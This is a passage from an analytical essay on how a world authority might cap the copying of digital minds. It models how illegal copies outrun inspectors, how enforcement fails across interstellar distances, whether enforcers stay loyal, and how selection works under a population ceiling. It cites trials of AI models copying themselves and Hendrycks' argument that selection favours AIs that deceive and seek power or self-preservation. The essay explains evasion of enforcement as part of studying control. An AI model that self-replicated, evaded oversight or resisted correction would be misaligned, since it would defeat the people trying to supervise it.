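Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection could extend this trend, although wider use of cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to create. States might also join because a singleton could end arms races and prevent a wasteful scramble for space. Assadi accepts the trend but gives equal attention to the fact that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

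He describes two main routes to a world government. Countries might give up power voluntarily, perhaps to existing institutions. At present these have little force of their own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that is trying to build a bomb, but it cannot use force to stop that country. A new religion or ideology might do more. Assadi notes that someone in the year 600 asking which state would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

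The other route is conquest, which uneven growth could make possible. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country that now has 15% to about 95%. If several countries accelerated together, however, the balance of power might hardly change. One state might therefore conquer the rest under the same conditions in which Shulman expects a limit to fail, and the conqueror would probably be one that had allowed free copying. It could then impose a worldwide limit, but its own population would already have gone through the competition that the limit was meant to prevent.

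Forethought's essay calls a global hegemon in the decades after AGI "reasonably likely". Assadi gives no probability of his own. He offers a formula for what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Let E be such a future, G a world government, C strong coordination among states and D a strong advantage for defence. If competition is bound to decide the outcome when all three are missing, then

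P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C, given no G) × P(no D, given neither G nor C).

With invented probabilities of 50%, 50% and 70%, the result is at least 17.5%. Setting all three to about 20% would bring the minimum below 1%, but that requires being fairly confident at every step that humanity will find a way out. The figure is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, and Assadi would lower the result to account for it.

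A high probability would not by itself justify working towards a world government. Assadi suspects that efforts to prevent an evolutionary future would achieve little, since people who expect competition to decide the outcome should also doubt their own power to change it. He thinks promoting coordination between states may be more promising, partly because a world government could become tyrannical. Hanson doubts that any such power would last forever. He argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even one that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

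Timing could be a greater obstacle than politics. Shulman thinks emulations would try to form a singleton to escape ruthless competition if they could solve the coordination problems, and that they would have to do so before they spread through space. By then, selection might have given them values that humans would find alien. He would therefore choose and test the first emulations for benevolence, so that any authority they later formed would be closer to what humans want.

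## Cheating, detection and distance

With a world authority in place, no rival state could outgrow the limit, but some minds and some owners of computers would still break it. Most laws still work when a few people break them. If one taxpayer in a billion cheats, the treasury loses very little. An illegal copy does more damage, because it can make further illegal copies.

Suppose a single evader, a mind or group that creates minds outside the rules, lives among a billion compliant minds whose number stays constant. If its lineage doubles every month, it has about a thousand members after 10 months, a million after 20 and slightly more than a billion after 30, when it outnumbers the compliant minds. If evaders were a thousand times rarer, outnumbering the compliant minds would take only 10 months longer.

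The lineage is hard to notice for most of that time because after 20 months it still makes up only 0.1% of the population. Testing everyone from the start would catch it earlier but would also flag some innocent minds. If the test wrongly flagged one in a million, inspectors would have to deal with 1,000 false alarms to find the one real evader.

The calculation also assumes that there is enough hardware for a second billion minds. On Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, about a million advanced AI chips might remain untraceable. If each could run one mind, the hidden lineage would occupy them all after 20 months and then stop growing until it got more chips. An authority that controlled the supply of new chips could therefore keep cheating small even if it never caught anybody, provided minds could not run on ordinary computers.

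An evader could be a firm that runs extra copies for profit, or a digital mind that copies itself on its own. Recent evaluations show that AI systems can copy themselves in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes trials in which GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process after Anthropic had removed some security steps. LiFO's *AI που «αντιγράφει τον εαυτό του»* reports an 81% success rate for the best model in Palisade Research's trials on deliberately vulnerable computers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the overall evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and calls the remaining gap to realistic conditions "substantial".

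### A model of detection

In the simplest model, each illegal mind makes copies at an average rate b while it is free, and inspectors find and stop it at an average rate d. Stopping a mind means preventing it from making copies, not killing it. If b is 1 a month and d is 2 a month, an illegal mind stays free for an average of half a month and makes an average of half a copy in that time. In general, it makes an average of b/d copies, which is the equivalent of an epidemic's reproduction number.

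Let q be the probability that an outbreak started by one illegal mind eventually dies out. Either the inspectors find that mind before it copies, which has probability d/(b + d), or it copies first, which has probability b/(b + d). After it copies there are two free minds, and the outbreak dies out only if both of their lines do. So

q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q².

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is the correct probability. If d is at least b, every outbreak dies out. If b is greater than d, a single outbreak escapes with probability

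1 − d/b.

The same reasoning gives the average size of an outbreak when d is greater than b. Let M be the average number of illegal minds in it, counting the first and all those the inspectors later stop. Finding the first mind before it copies leaves a total of one, and a copy turns one outbreak into two, each with an average size of M. So M = d/(b + d) + 2bM/(b + d), which simplifies to

M = d/(d − b).

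With b at 1 and d at 2, the average outbreak has two members. Two thirds of outbreaks end before the first mind makes any copy, and fewer than one in ten million ever pass 100 members. With b at 1 and d at 0.5, half of all outbreaks escape. Among ten independent outbreaks, at least one would then almost certainly escape, since the chance that all ten die out is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

| Rate of stopping, d (with b = 1) | Average size of an outbreak | Chance that one outbreak escapes | Chance that at least one of ten escapes |
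|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no finite average | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | no finite average | 10% | 65% |
| 0.5 | no finite average | 50% | 99.9% |

If the authority only just keeps pace, so that d equals b, every outbreak eventually dies out, but about one in 1,800 passes a million members first, if there is enough hardware for them. The authority would therefore want d to be comfortably higher than b.

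With such a margin, the authority would not have to prevent all cheating. Suppose 1,000 new outbreaks begin every month, with b at 1 and d at 2. On average, 1,000 illegal minds are free at any time, and the inspectors stop 2,000 a month. Since the authority does not kill the minds it stops, it has to find room for 24,000 more each year. It could keep to the ceiling by subtracting these from the next year's quota, but honest applicants would lose those places.

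The faster the minds can copy, the faster inspectors must work. A lineage that would double every month if left alone has a b of about 0.69 a month, so inspectors have to find each illegal mind within about six weeks on average. That limit falls to ten days for a lineage that would double every week, and to 35 hours for one that would double every day. Slower inspection still delays growth. With b at 1 a month and d at 0.5, an outbreak that escapes takes about 41 months to reach a billion members, instead of about 21 without inspection.

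### Where the model is too simple

The model assumes that copies never run out of hardware or energy. In practice, shortages would limit how large an outbreak could become, but they would make little difference to whether it escapes, because that usually depends on what happens while it is small. If inspectors confiscate a computer every time they find an illegal mind, they also leave less hardware for other illegal minds. Even an outbreak that has escaped will then shrink eventually, unless the evaders can replace the computers they lose.

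The model also treats each discovery as separate, whereas one illegal mind may lead inspectors to its relatives. A copy has all of the original's memories up to the moment of copying, and records on its computer may show where other copies went. In the most favourable case, finding any member would expose the whole outbreak. As an outbreak grows, the rate of copying and the rate at which inspectors find members rise in the same proportion, so the chance that inspectors find a member before anyone makes another copy is d/(b + d) at every size. Every outbreak then ends, however slow the inspectors are, and the average size is 1 + b/d. If b is 1 and d is 0.5, the average outbreak has three members. With the same values, half of outbreaks would escape if inspectors had to find each mind separately.

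Full exposure is probably unrealistic, but partial exposure may be enough. If each discovery exposed one more mind on average, d would in effect double, so a d of 0.5 would match a b of 1. To achieve this, inspectors might have to search a captured mind's memories, which would be a far more serious intrusion than searching a house.

Identical copies are also likely to be caught or missed together, because a flaw in a test that lets one through may let them all through. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the authority's test cannot detect a particular kind of mind at all, and that ten people each start an outbreak of that kind. The chance that at least one escapes is then about 50%, compared with 99.9% if the ten outcomes were independent. But if one escapes, the others probably do too, and the authority faces ten growing populations at once.

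An average detection rate is misleading when some evaders are harder to find than others. Suppose the rate is 2 for 90% of evaders and 0.5 for the other 10%, and that copies are as hard to find as their originals. The average is 1.85, well above a b of 1, but half of the outbreaks in the harder group still escape, which is 5% of all outbreaks. Among a hundred outbreaks, the probability of at least one escape is more than 99%. The authority therefore needs to know how well it finds the most elusive evaders, but it has the least data about them. Because copies inherit this elusiveness, the hardest lineages to find would also make up a growing share of those still free.

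Officials may help evaders, as local officials in China helped families hide children. If inspectors everywhere ignore a fraction c of what they find, the effective rate of stopping is (1 − c)d. With b at 1 and d at 2, they could ignore up to half of what they find before outbreaks began to escape. Corruption is more dangerous when it is concentrated. If one region has 1% of the world's hardware and its inspectors never stop anyone, the worldwide average rate of stopping hardly changes, but an outbreak in that region can grow until it fills all the hardware there.

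Shulman's joint inspection teams would help with this, since any member could raise the alarm alone. If each of a team's five members had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five were corrupt would be 1 in 100,000. But five copies of one officer would probably all accept the same bribe or believe the same lie, so the chance would stay close to 10%. Mixing lineages therefore protects much more than adding copies of a trusted officer.

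### Enforcement across space

A signal can reach any computer on Earth in a fraction of a second, but space colonies would be much further away. Suppose that an authority on Earth has to hear about each illegal copy and send back an order to stop it, and that machines in the colony always obey. If the two signals take a total time T, a mind that copies at rate b makes bT copies before the order arrives. Outbreaks shrink only if bT is less than 1, so the population, if unchecked, must take more than about 0.69T to double.

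| Where the illegal copy starts | Time for the report and the order | Shortest doubling time Earth could control |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Mars, at its farthest | 45 minutes | 31 minutes |
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 5.9 years |
| A star 100 light years away | 200 years | 140 years |

Signals would therefore be fast enough throughout the inner solar system, but they would work only if the colony's machines obeyed them. If the authority had to send police to the nearest star at a tenth of the speed of light, they would arrive about 47 years after the offence. Long before then, a lineage that doubled every month would have used up all the colony's hardware.

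Enforcement in other star systems would therefore need enforcers who already lived there, and the authority would have to trust them for centuries without being able to correct them quickly. Bostrom calls this "at root a technical problem". His solution, in a note to his 2004 paper, is to give every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require colonisers to ensure that all their offspring shared this desire. As technology improved, they would have to check their offspring more strictly, so that the probability of defection approached zero. Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone wide expansion until it had the technology to do this.

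The checks would have to be extremely reliable because there would be so many of them. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, calculates that robot probes that each built two copies per generation could reach a population of 424 billion after 24 generations, enough to fill the galaxy. To keep the chance of even one defection below 1%, the risk for each copy would have to be less than about 1 in 42 trillion. Because the population in this example triples each generation, the expected number of new defectors would grow even if the risk per copy were falling towards zero, unless it fell by at least two thirds per generation.

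A few defectors need not be fatal to Bostrom's proposal, however, because loyal neighbours might stop each one before it spread. The proposal is therefore more plausible if loyal colonies settle close together than if each ship goes off alone.

Ellery suggests programming self-replicating probes with a limit on the number of generations they can produce. The limit would resemble the Hayflick limit, the maximum number of times a normal human cell can divide. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that a machine can detect and repair copying mistakes, would protect it against mutation. With a limit of ten generations, one lineage of Ellery's probes could number at most about 89,000. Inspectors wouldn't have to follow the probes, and long communication delays wouldn't matter.

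The codes work less well for minds that learn. Bostrom agrees that they could make copying errors negligible, but warns that growth, learning and new abilities might still change what a mind wants in unpredicted ways. Preventing this completely might require a static society that banned experimentation. Ellery would avoid the problem by storing a probe's control program in a form that the probe could not alter. But he says that a probe needs a lot of autonomy, and probably some ability to learn, to cope with unfamiliar star systems. A built-in limit is therefore easiest to trust in a simple machine and may be hardest to trust in a mind that could run a colony.

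Shulman's view that a singleton would have to form before minds dispersed through space follows from these delays. A colony founded earlier would have no built-in loyalty to the singleton and might be too far away to conquer. Combined with Bostrom's proposal, this means the singleton must form first, then learn how to make colonisers reliably loyal, and only then let them leave. Until then, it would also have to stop everyone else from leaving. If a ship left without permission, a pursuer travelling at the same speed could only arrive after it.

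Preventing departures may be easier than finding hidden computers, because a starship needs a great deal of energy. Ellery notes that fast interstellar craft might be detectable by their X-ray or gamma-ray emissions. The authority might also decide never to let anyone leave. The astronomer Frank Drake lists this among the possible reasons nobody has colonised the Earth, because civilisations may fear that colonies "no longer under their governmental control" would attack them. A permanent ban would keep the whole population within reach of enforcement, but it would give up nearly all the resources in the universe.

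### Population limits among spacefaring societies

Drake's suggestion belongs to an older debate among astronomers about whether population limits could explain why there is no sign of extraterrestrial visitors. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about a million years, so other civilisations would already be here if they existed. Newman and Sagan replied in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978; journal article 1981) that Hart had confused the speed of the ships with the speed at which settlement would spread.

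They begin by claiming that every lasting society must practise "stringent population control", which is close to the premise behind limiting the creation of minds. They use an example from the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner, in which humanity grows by 2% a year and its frontier expands at the speed of light. After 500 years, every habitable planet within about 160 light years would be as crowded as the Earth, and growth would then have to slow because the frontier could not move any faster.

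Newman and Sagan think immortals would need even stricter population control than mortals, because deaths would free very few places. The same reasoning applies to digital minds with backups. They also suspect that immortals would avoid dangerous voyages, and that selection would favour those who cared most about staying alive. The result might be a civilisation committed to staying as it was and reluctant to colonise.

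To estimate how fast settlement spreads, they borrowed equations from population biology. Let p be the population density at a place, pₛ the highest density the place can support, γ the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and D a measure of how readily people move. In one dimension, the simplest version is

∂p/∂t = γp(1 − p/pₛ) + D ∂²p/∂x².

The first term on the right describes growth that slows as a place fills up, and the second describes movement from crowded places to emptier ones. The solution is a wave of settlement with a speed of 2√(Dγ). In the version Newman and Sagan prefer, people become more likely to leave as their surroundings fill up, and the wave is slower, at about 0.7√(Dγ) or less. Because the speed is proportional to the square root of the growth rate, cutting that rate by a factor of 100 slows the wave by only a factor of 10.

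With a growth rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and what they considered plausible rates of emigration, the frontier advances about three light years in a million years, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft. The nearest civilisation would have to last about 30 million years to reach Earth and would settle more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way. If it kept its population constant, it would need about 13 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

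Only the second of these figures describes a deliberate limit. In the 30-million-year case, populations stop growing because their planets are full, much as minds in Hanson's economy stop copying when another copy could not earn enough to support itself. Newman and Sagan's result shows how slowly a society with a ceiling would spread, but it is no evidence that any society could enforce one.

The slow speed may not apply to digital minds either. A growth rate of 1 in 10,000 a year means the population doubles about every 7,000 years. If it doubled every week instead, the formula would have the frontier moving about 600 times faster, at roughly 0.2% of the speed of light, if hardware kept up and people emigrated at the same rate. Newman and Sagan also assumed that interstellar colonies would be enormously expensive, partly because they would need life support for thousands of people, but a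 ship full of computers would need much less life support.

Similar equations describe an illegal population that spreads from place to place while inspectors try to stop it. Newman and Sagan mention J. V. Noble's model of the plague that reached Europe in 1347, which has one rate for infection and another for removal by death or recovery. An illegal population's net growth rate is b − d, where b is its rate of growth without enforcement and d is the rate at which enforcement removes its members. Its frontier would slow as d approached b and stop when they were equal, but only if d stayed as high at the frontier as at home.

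In E. M. Jones's earlier simulations, settlement advances faster, at about a tenth of the speed of the ships, because every full planet keeps sending out colonists. Newman and Sagan object that old, crowded worlds would have few resources to spare and that only worlds near the frontier would send ships. This is plausible for planets that filled up through unrestrained growth, but a world that capped its population early might have plenty to spare and could send out as many ships as its people wanted.

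Ellery rejects the comparison with diffusion, at least for self-replicating probes, which travel to explore rather than to relieve crowding. He estimates that they could fill the galaxy in about a million years, whatever the population at home. He also repeats Hart's objection that an explanation based on social choices has to apply to every civilisation, because a single one that sent out probes would be enough to fill the galaxy. Newman and Sagan speculate that a very old civilisation might enforce a "Codex Galactica", a law against colonising or contacting inhabited planets. Such a civilisation would be a galactic singleton, and it would have the same difficulty with exceptions as an authority facing one evader in a billion.

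The lack of visitors cannot show which side is right, because there would be none if every civilisation restrained itself, if expansion were very slow, or if, as Ellery concludes, there were nobody else in the galaxy.

According to a forum post, *[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to destroy their makers or to reproduce beyond any reasonable limit. Ellery answers that the probes would be so useful that not every civilisation would give them up, and that error-correcting codes could prevent such mutations. He may well be right about the codes, which would make it safer for a careful society to build replicators. But they would restrain only machines whose builders chose to include a limit.

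## Natural selection under a fixed ceiling

Even if the authority caught every evader, the population could turn into one that nobody wanted. A ceiling fixes how many minds exist, but each year some minds end and others replace them. A type that fills even slightly more than its share of those places becomes more common, so selection continues in a full population.

### How one type takes over

The standard way to calculate this is the Moran model, which the statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958. The population has a fixed size, N. At each step, one random member dies and another leaves a copy in its place. A new type has relative fitness r if each of its members is r times as likely as an ordinary member to leave that copy. For example, if ordinary members enter 99 of every 100 lotteries for places and a new type of mind enters all of them, the new type's r is about 1.01.

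Whenever the number of minds of the new type changes, it is r times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. From this it follows that the descendants of a single individual eventually fill every place with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

With r at 1.01 and N at 10 billion, the new type has about a 1% chance of taking over. Otherwise it dies out by chance, usually while it has only a few members. A type with no advantage has a chance of 1/N, or one in 10 billion. For a large N the formula reduces to 1 − 1/r, which has the same form as the chance that an illegal outbreak escapes the inspectors, with r in place of b/d.

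If new variants keep arising, one is likely to take over eventually, even if each has only a 1% chance. After about 460 variants with a 1% advantage have appeared, the chance that at least one takes over is 99%. A firm could also avoid most of the risk of early bad luck by buying 500 places at once for such a variant, which would then have a 99.3% chance of taking over.

A successful takeover takes roughly 2 ln(N)/s generations, where s is r − 1 and a generation is the average time before a place changes hands. If N is 10 billion and s is 0.01, this is about 4,600 generations, or 88 years at one generation a week. The new type makes up less than 0.1% of the population for the first 31 of those years, then grows from 0.1% to 99.9% in about 26 years.

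| Average time before a place changes hands | Takeover with a 1% advantage | Takeover with a 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 week | 88 years | 9 years |
| 1 year | 4,600 years | 460 years |
| 1,000 years | 4.6 million years | 460,000 years |

How long a type takes to take over depends far more on turnover than on the height of the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 10 billion to 10 trillion minds lengthens a takeover by only 30%. If minds lived for 1,000 years on average, they would have millions of years to notice and respond to a type with a 1% advantage. If employers deleted and replaced their workers every day, there would be 13 years to do so. Selection also speeds up while the ceiling is being raised, because types compete for the new places as well as the vacated ones.

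Selection by auction could be faster than anything in the table. In the earlier example, minds willing to live on 1,000 a year outbid minds that wanted 10,000. If the frugal minds won every auction, the others could not replace the members they lost, and their number would shrink by 63% each generation. A population of ten billion would fall to one after about 23 generations, or less than six months at one generation a week.

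### What selection might remove

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition might eliminate eudaemonic agents, the conscious minds that still do some things for their own sake. He doesn't claim that either will happen.

In one scenario, emulations outsource more and more of their thinking. A specialist module does arithmetic more cheaply than they can, another chooses their words, and eventually a third makes their decisions. Emulations who insist on thinking for themselves lose out to those who don't. The result might be a rich and technologically advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious, but the most successful life consists of uninterrupted dull work.

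Jokes and dancing may not survive among digital minds, even though evolution produced them. One explanation for why they evolved is that such displays are hard to fake and so advertise health, status or useful allies, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom answers that many displays evolved to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind directly, which would be a better test of its qualities, much as a lender today asks for bank statements and ignores the borrower's watch. And some displays are not worth preserving, such as the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed large amounts of their own wealth. The point about auditors seems the strongest for digital minds, because their code can be inspected in a way that brains cannot.

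A ceiling could keep incomes high enough for everyone to afford hobbies, but minds with hobbies would still be at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a playful mind spends a tenth of its time on music and jokes and earns 90, while a drudge works all the time and earns 100. If minds win places in proportion to their incomes, the drudge's relative fitness, r, is 1.11. A single drudge among 10 billion playful minds then has a 10% chance of founding a lineage that takes over. At one generation a week, the takeover would take about eight years.

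### Preventing unwanted variants

One of Bostrom's two remedies is to stop minds like the drudge from arising. Somebody could check several times that a copy is identical to its original before running it. Designers could also encrypt a replicator's control system so that any random change would almost certainly destroy it.

But as with space colonists, accurate copying does not stop a mind from changing as it learns, and a copy that passed every check could turn into a drudge years later. Emulations who share modules add more variety, because two modules that are harmless separately may behave unexpectedly together. A static society could prevent all this, but Bostrom considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

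Bostrom's second objection would apply even if minds never changed. Some people alive today would copy themselves many times if they could, and would give up leisure to do it. Accurate copying would preserve their preferences as well as anyone else's. If they started as 10 million of 10 billion minds (0.1%) and had a 1% advantage, bad luck could not realistically stop their lineages. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make such people disappear. He would therefore use prevention only in particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

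### Changing what is rewarded

Bostrom's other remedy, taxes and subsidies, lets the drudges exist but changes how well they do. He prefers this to a ban on outsourcing mental work because people could still use specialist modules where the gains are greatest.

A 12% income tax on the drudge leaves it with 88, slightly less than the playful mind's 90, and lowers its r from 1.11 to 0.98. The chance that its lineage takes over a population of 10 billion falls from 10% to a number with more than 90 million zeros after the decimal point. Such a small change is enough because selection then works in the authority's favour each time a place passes from one mind to another.

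However, the tax has to rise as the drudge becomes more productive. If the drudge learns to earn 120, a 12% tax leaves it with 106 and it regains its advantage, so the authority has to raise the rate above 25%. The tax also works only where places are won with income. In a lottery, the authority would have to change who could enter or how many tickets each entrant received.

Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt that play would survive if the people who value it had to pay for it themselves, even though nobody taxes investment today to protect concerts. The more productive minds might rob the others, either directly or by influencing the law. The values of the playful minds might also change. If one in 1,000 became a drudge each generation and none changed back, half of them would have become drudges after about 690 generations, even if both types were equally good at winning places. The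 survival of eudaemonic minds is also a public good. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each spends the money on something else because they know their own contribution will make hardly any difference.

The greatest difficulty may be deciding who qualifies for the lower tax. The authority would need to test whether a mind was conscious and enjoyed things for their own sake, and selection would then favour minds that passed the test with the fewest resources. If the test required an hour of music a day, the most successful minds would play for exactly an hour and might not enjoy it. Bostrom's proposal can therefore work only as well as the authority understands what it wants to preserve. The authority would not have to sort every mind, though, because Bostrom would tolerate the many non-eudaemonic agents that are useful or harmless and restrict only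 those that threaten to take the others' resources.

### Whether the enforcers stay loyal

Both remedies require an authority whose aims stay the same for as long as the limit lasts. But enforcers are also minds that learn and compete. For example, if an agency copied the officers who closed the most cases, it would gradually fill with officers who were good at closing cases, whether or not they still cared about the limit.

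*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed argument that this problem has a solution, and Forethought's account of an AI-enforced constitution draws on it. The paper claims that AGI would make it possible to build institutions so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt them. Such an institution would keep copies of the digital record of its values in many places and correct any errors in them. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

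Storage is the easier part. Suppose, with invented figures, that an institution keeps ten copies in different places, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ruined in any year, and that damaged copies are replaced every year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹ over a billion years. This calculation holds only if the ten risks are independent, so it doesn't cover a worldwide catastrophe.

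An intact file does not guarantee that anybody will act on it. If an AGI kept its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, it could learn freely without altering them, but nobody knows whether AGI will be built that way. If it isn't, the institution would have to watch for changes in what its systems valued. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an extreme option, which is to prevent any reasoning that might change those values. This would end progress in philosophy and create another version of Bostrom's fossilized world, though perhaps only the enforcers would have to be restricted in this way.

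The exception for intelligent action is a large one when the institution's task is to limit copying, because evaders would have a great deal to gain by corrupting the enforcers. The argument is also only about what would be possible, not what anyone will do. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his own case that AI could make this the most important century in history, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

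Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* is more confident and expects the means of locking in values to arrive soon. It puts the chance that an explosion in AI capabilities begins within ten years at more than one in three, and many of these means could follow in quick succession. One reader asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. Perfect storage would not settle such a conflict, because it would preserve each side's aims exactly.

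### Worker policing in insects

Insect colonies were restraining reproduction among their members long before human states existed. In many ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Yet in a honeybee colony with a queen, at most about one worker in 1,000 does so. Other workers destroy the eggs, which biologists call worker policing. In some species the queen does the policing, either alongside the workers or in their place.

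Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested whether this threat keeps workers from laying eggs. They compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, all with one queen per colony. They used dissections to find the percentage of workers with active ovaries, which they took as the percentage reproducing. They measured policing by how much less likely a worker's egg was to survive than a queen's. In some species they tracked the survival of both kinds of egg, typically for about a day. In others they compared the share of workers' sons among male eggs with their share among adult males.

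| Species | Effectiveness of policing | Workers reproducing, queen present | Workers reproducing, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Wasp *Vespula rufa* | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Hornet *Vespa crabro* | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Honeybee *Apis mellifera* | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |
| Wasp *Vespula vulgaris* | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |

Across all ten species, fewer workers reproduced where policing was better (correlation −0.94). The pattern remained after Wenseleers and Ratnieks allowed for similarities between related species.

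Kinship was the main alternative explanation. Workers might hold back voluntarily because they are helping to raise close relatives. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculated how far this would go. A worker who lays gains sons of her own, but the colony loses her labour and raises fewer of her relatives. In a large colony without policing, the two effects balance when the fraction of workers laying eggs is

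(1 − x)/(1 + x),

where x is the relatedness among workers. Full sisters in these species have an x of 0.75, which gives 14%. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so x is only 0.3 and the prediction is 54%. Without a queen, policing stops, and the observed share of 36% is fairly close to that prediction. Kinship alone therefore cannot explain why hardly any honeybee workers lay when there is a queen.

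The evidence is limited, because ten species is a small sample and losing the queen does more than switch off policing. A queenless colony raises a last batch of males before it dies out, so its workers have less to lose by laying. Still, the comparison across species and the comparison with queenless colonies both suggest that policing can deter reproduction as well as undo it, since there is little point in producing illegal offspring if almost none survive.

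Some workers evade policing. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other bees leave alone, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Workers of some Asian honeybees lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen who polices them. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in small worker cells develop into dwarf queens, which make up 86% of the queens raised but head only 22% of colonies. An authority that limited copying would likewise have to expect forged licences, copying in places without inspectors, attacks on the authority itself, and minds that pass for something they are not.

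Biologists disagree about why workers evolved to police one another. Ratnieks and Wenseleers emphasise relatedness. When a queen mates with several males, workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons. In species where this is true, an average of 0.14% of adult males are workers' sons, compared with 14% in species where the reverse is true. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that biologists have neglected another reason, the harm to the colony when workers lay eggs and stop working. Ratnieks and Wenseleers accept that relatedness leaves much unexplained, since workers in some species police even when the queen has mated only once.

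On either explanation, insect police have a stake in policing because it helps their own genes spread. An inspector of digital minds would have no such stake unless somebody gave it one. Insect policing also evolved through competition among many colonies, in which those with poor policing presumably left fewer daughter colonies. A world authority would have no competitors. The order that insect police maintain is also unattractive. A honeybee colony, for example, controls reproduction by reserving almost all of it for one female. Ratnieks and Wenseleers observe that coercion typically promotes inequality in insect societies, whereas among humans it often promotes fairness.

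### How bodies control cell division

An animal's body is a closer match to a fixed ceiling, because many adult organs stay about the same size while their cells die and divide. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) treat the body as a cooperative society of cells and cancer as cheating within it. A later article by one of them, *Principles of cooperation across systems*, lists five parts of this cooperation: cells limit their division, die when they should, split up the work, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells cheat on all five. In *Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer*, Maley, Boddy and colleagues (2025) propose cooperation as a new foundation for the list of traits that cancers share.

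Natural selection acts both among animals and among the cells inside each animal. A review titled *Cancer* explains that ordinary body cells give up their own reproduction to help pass on genes they all share. Selection among animals favours bodies whose cells show this restraint. Within a body, though, a cell that divides more than its neighbours leaves more descendants, even if they eventually kill the animal. Biologists use the Moran model to study how the descendants of such a cell take over a tissue.

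The human body is some evidence that a very large population can be kept under control, since it has tens of trillions of cells and most people die of something other than cancer. But a body only has to control its cells for some decades. Each new animal then begins from a single cell, so it usually inherits none of the cheaters that arose in its parents. Shulman's scheme of resetting police officers to a saved state would likewise remove cheaters that had arisen among the enforcers, but doing this to the whole population would end almost every mind in it.

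Controlled cell death is acceptable because a cell loses nothing that matters to it. Applying the same method to minds would mean killing people only because there were too many of them. Cells in one body are also nearly identical genetically, which gives them a common interest that citizens with different aims may lack.

The article on cooperation also raises the possibility that cells in advanced cancers start to cooperate again, this time in ways that benefit the tumour. Some might keep the ability to divide indefinitely while others stop dividing and support them. If evaders developed in a similar way, the authority could not count on them to cheat one another until their population collapsed.

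### Does selection apply to designed minds?

All of this assumes that digital minds will evolve in roughly the way animals do. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that they will. Natural selection requires only that traits vary, that they are passed on, and that some spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that do badly. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to give the most effective systems more work and independence, and he expects this to favour systems that deceive people, seek power and look after themselves.

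The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that meeting these conditions is not enough to make AI systems selfish. They compare AI development to breeding domestic animals. Just as breeders can choose docile animals to reproduce, developers with foresight can select AI systems for obedience and lack of aggression. Even a highly competitive market may reward these traits if customers want them. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that "went feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be very dangerous.

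The disagreement is mainly about who chooses what gets copied, and how freely. Breeders can select for docility until a rival with a less docile but more productive animal starts to take their customers. Under a fixed ceiling, the answer would depend on who owned the right to copy. If developers owned it and needed a licence each time they started a mind, digital minds would be closer to livestock, and selection would mostly follow the wishes of developers and licensing officials. Selection would be closer to what happens in the wild if each mind could copy itself whenever it won a place under the ceiling.

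Domestication does not remove Bostrom's worry either. A breeder who wants profitable, obedient workers may have no use for minds that play music for its own sake. Obedient workers who do nothing but work would be safer for humans than selfish ones, but no more eudaemonic.

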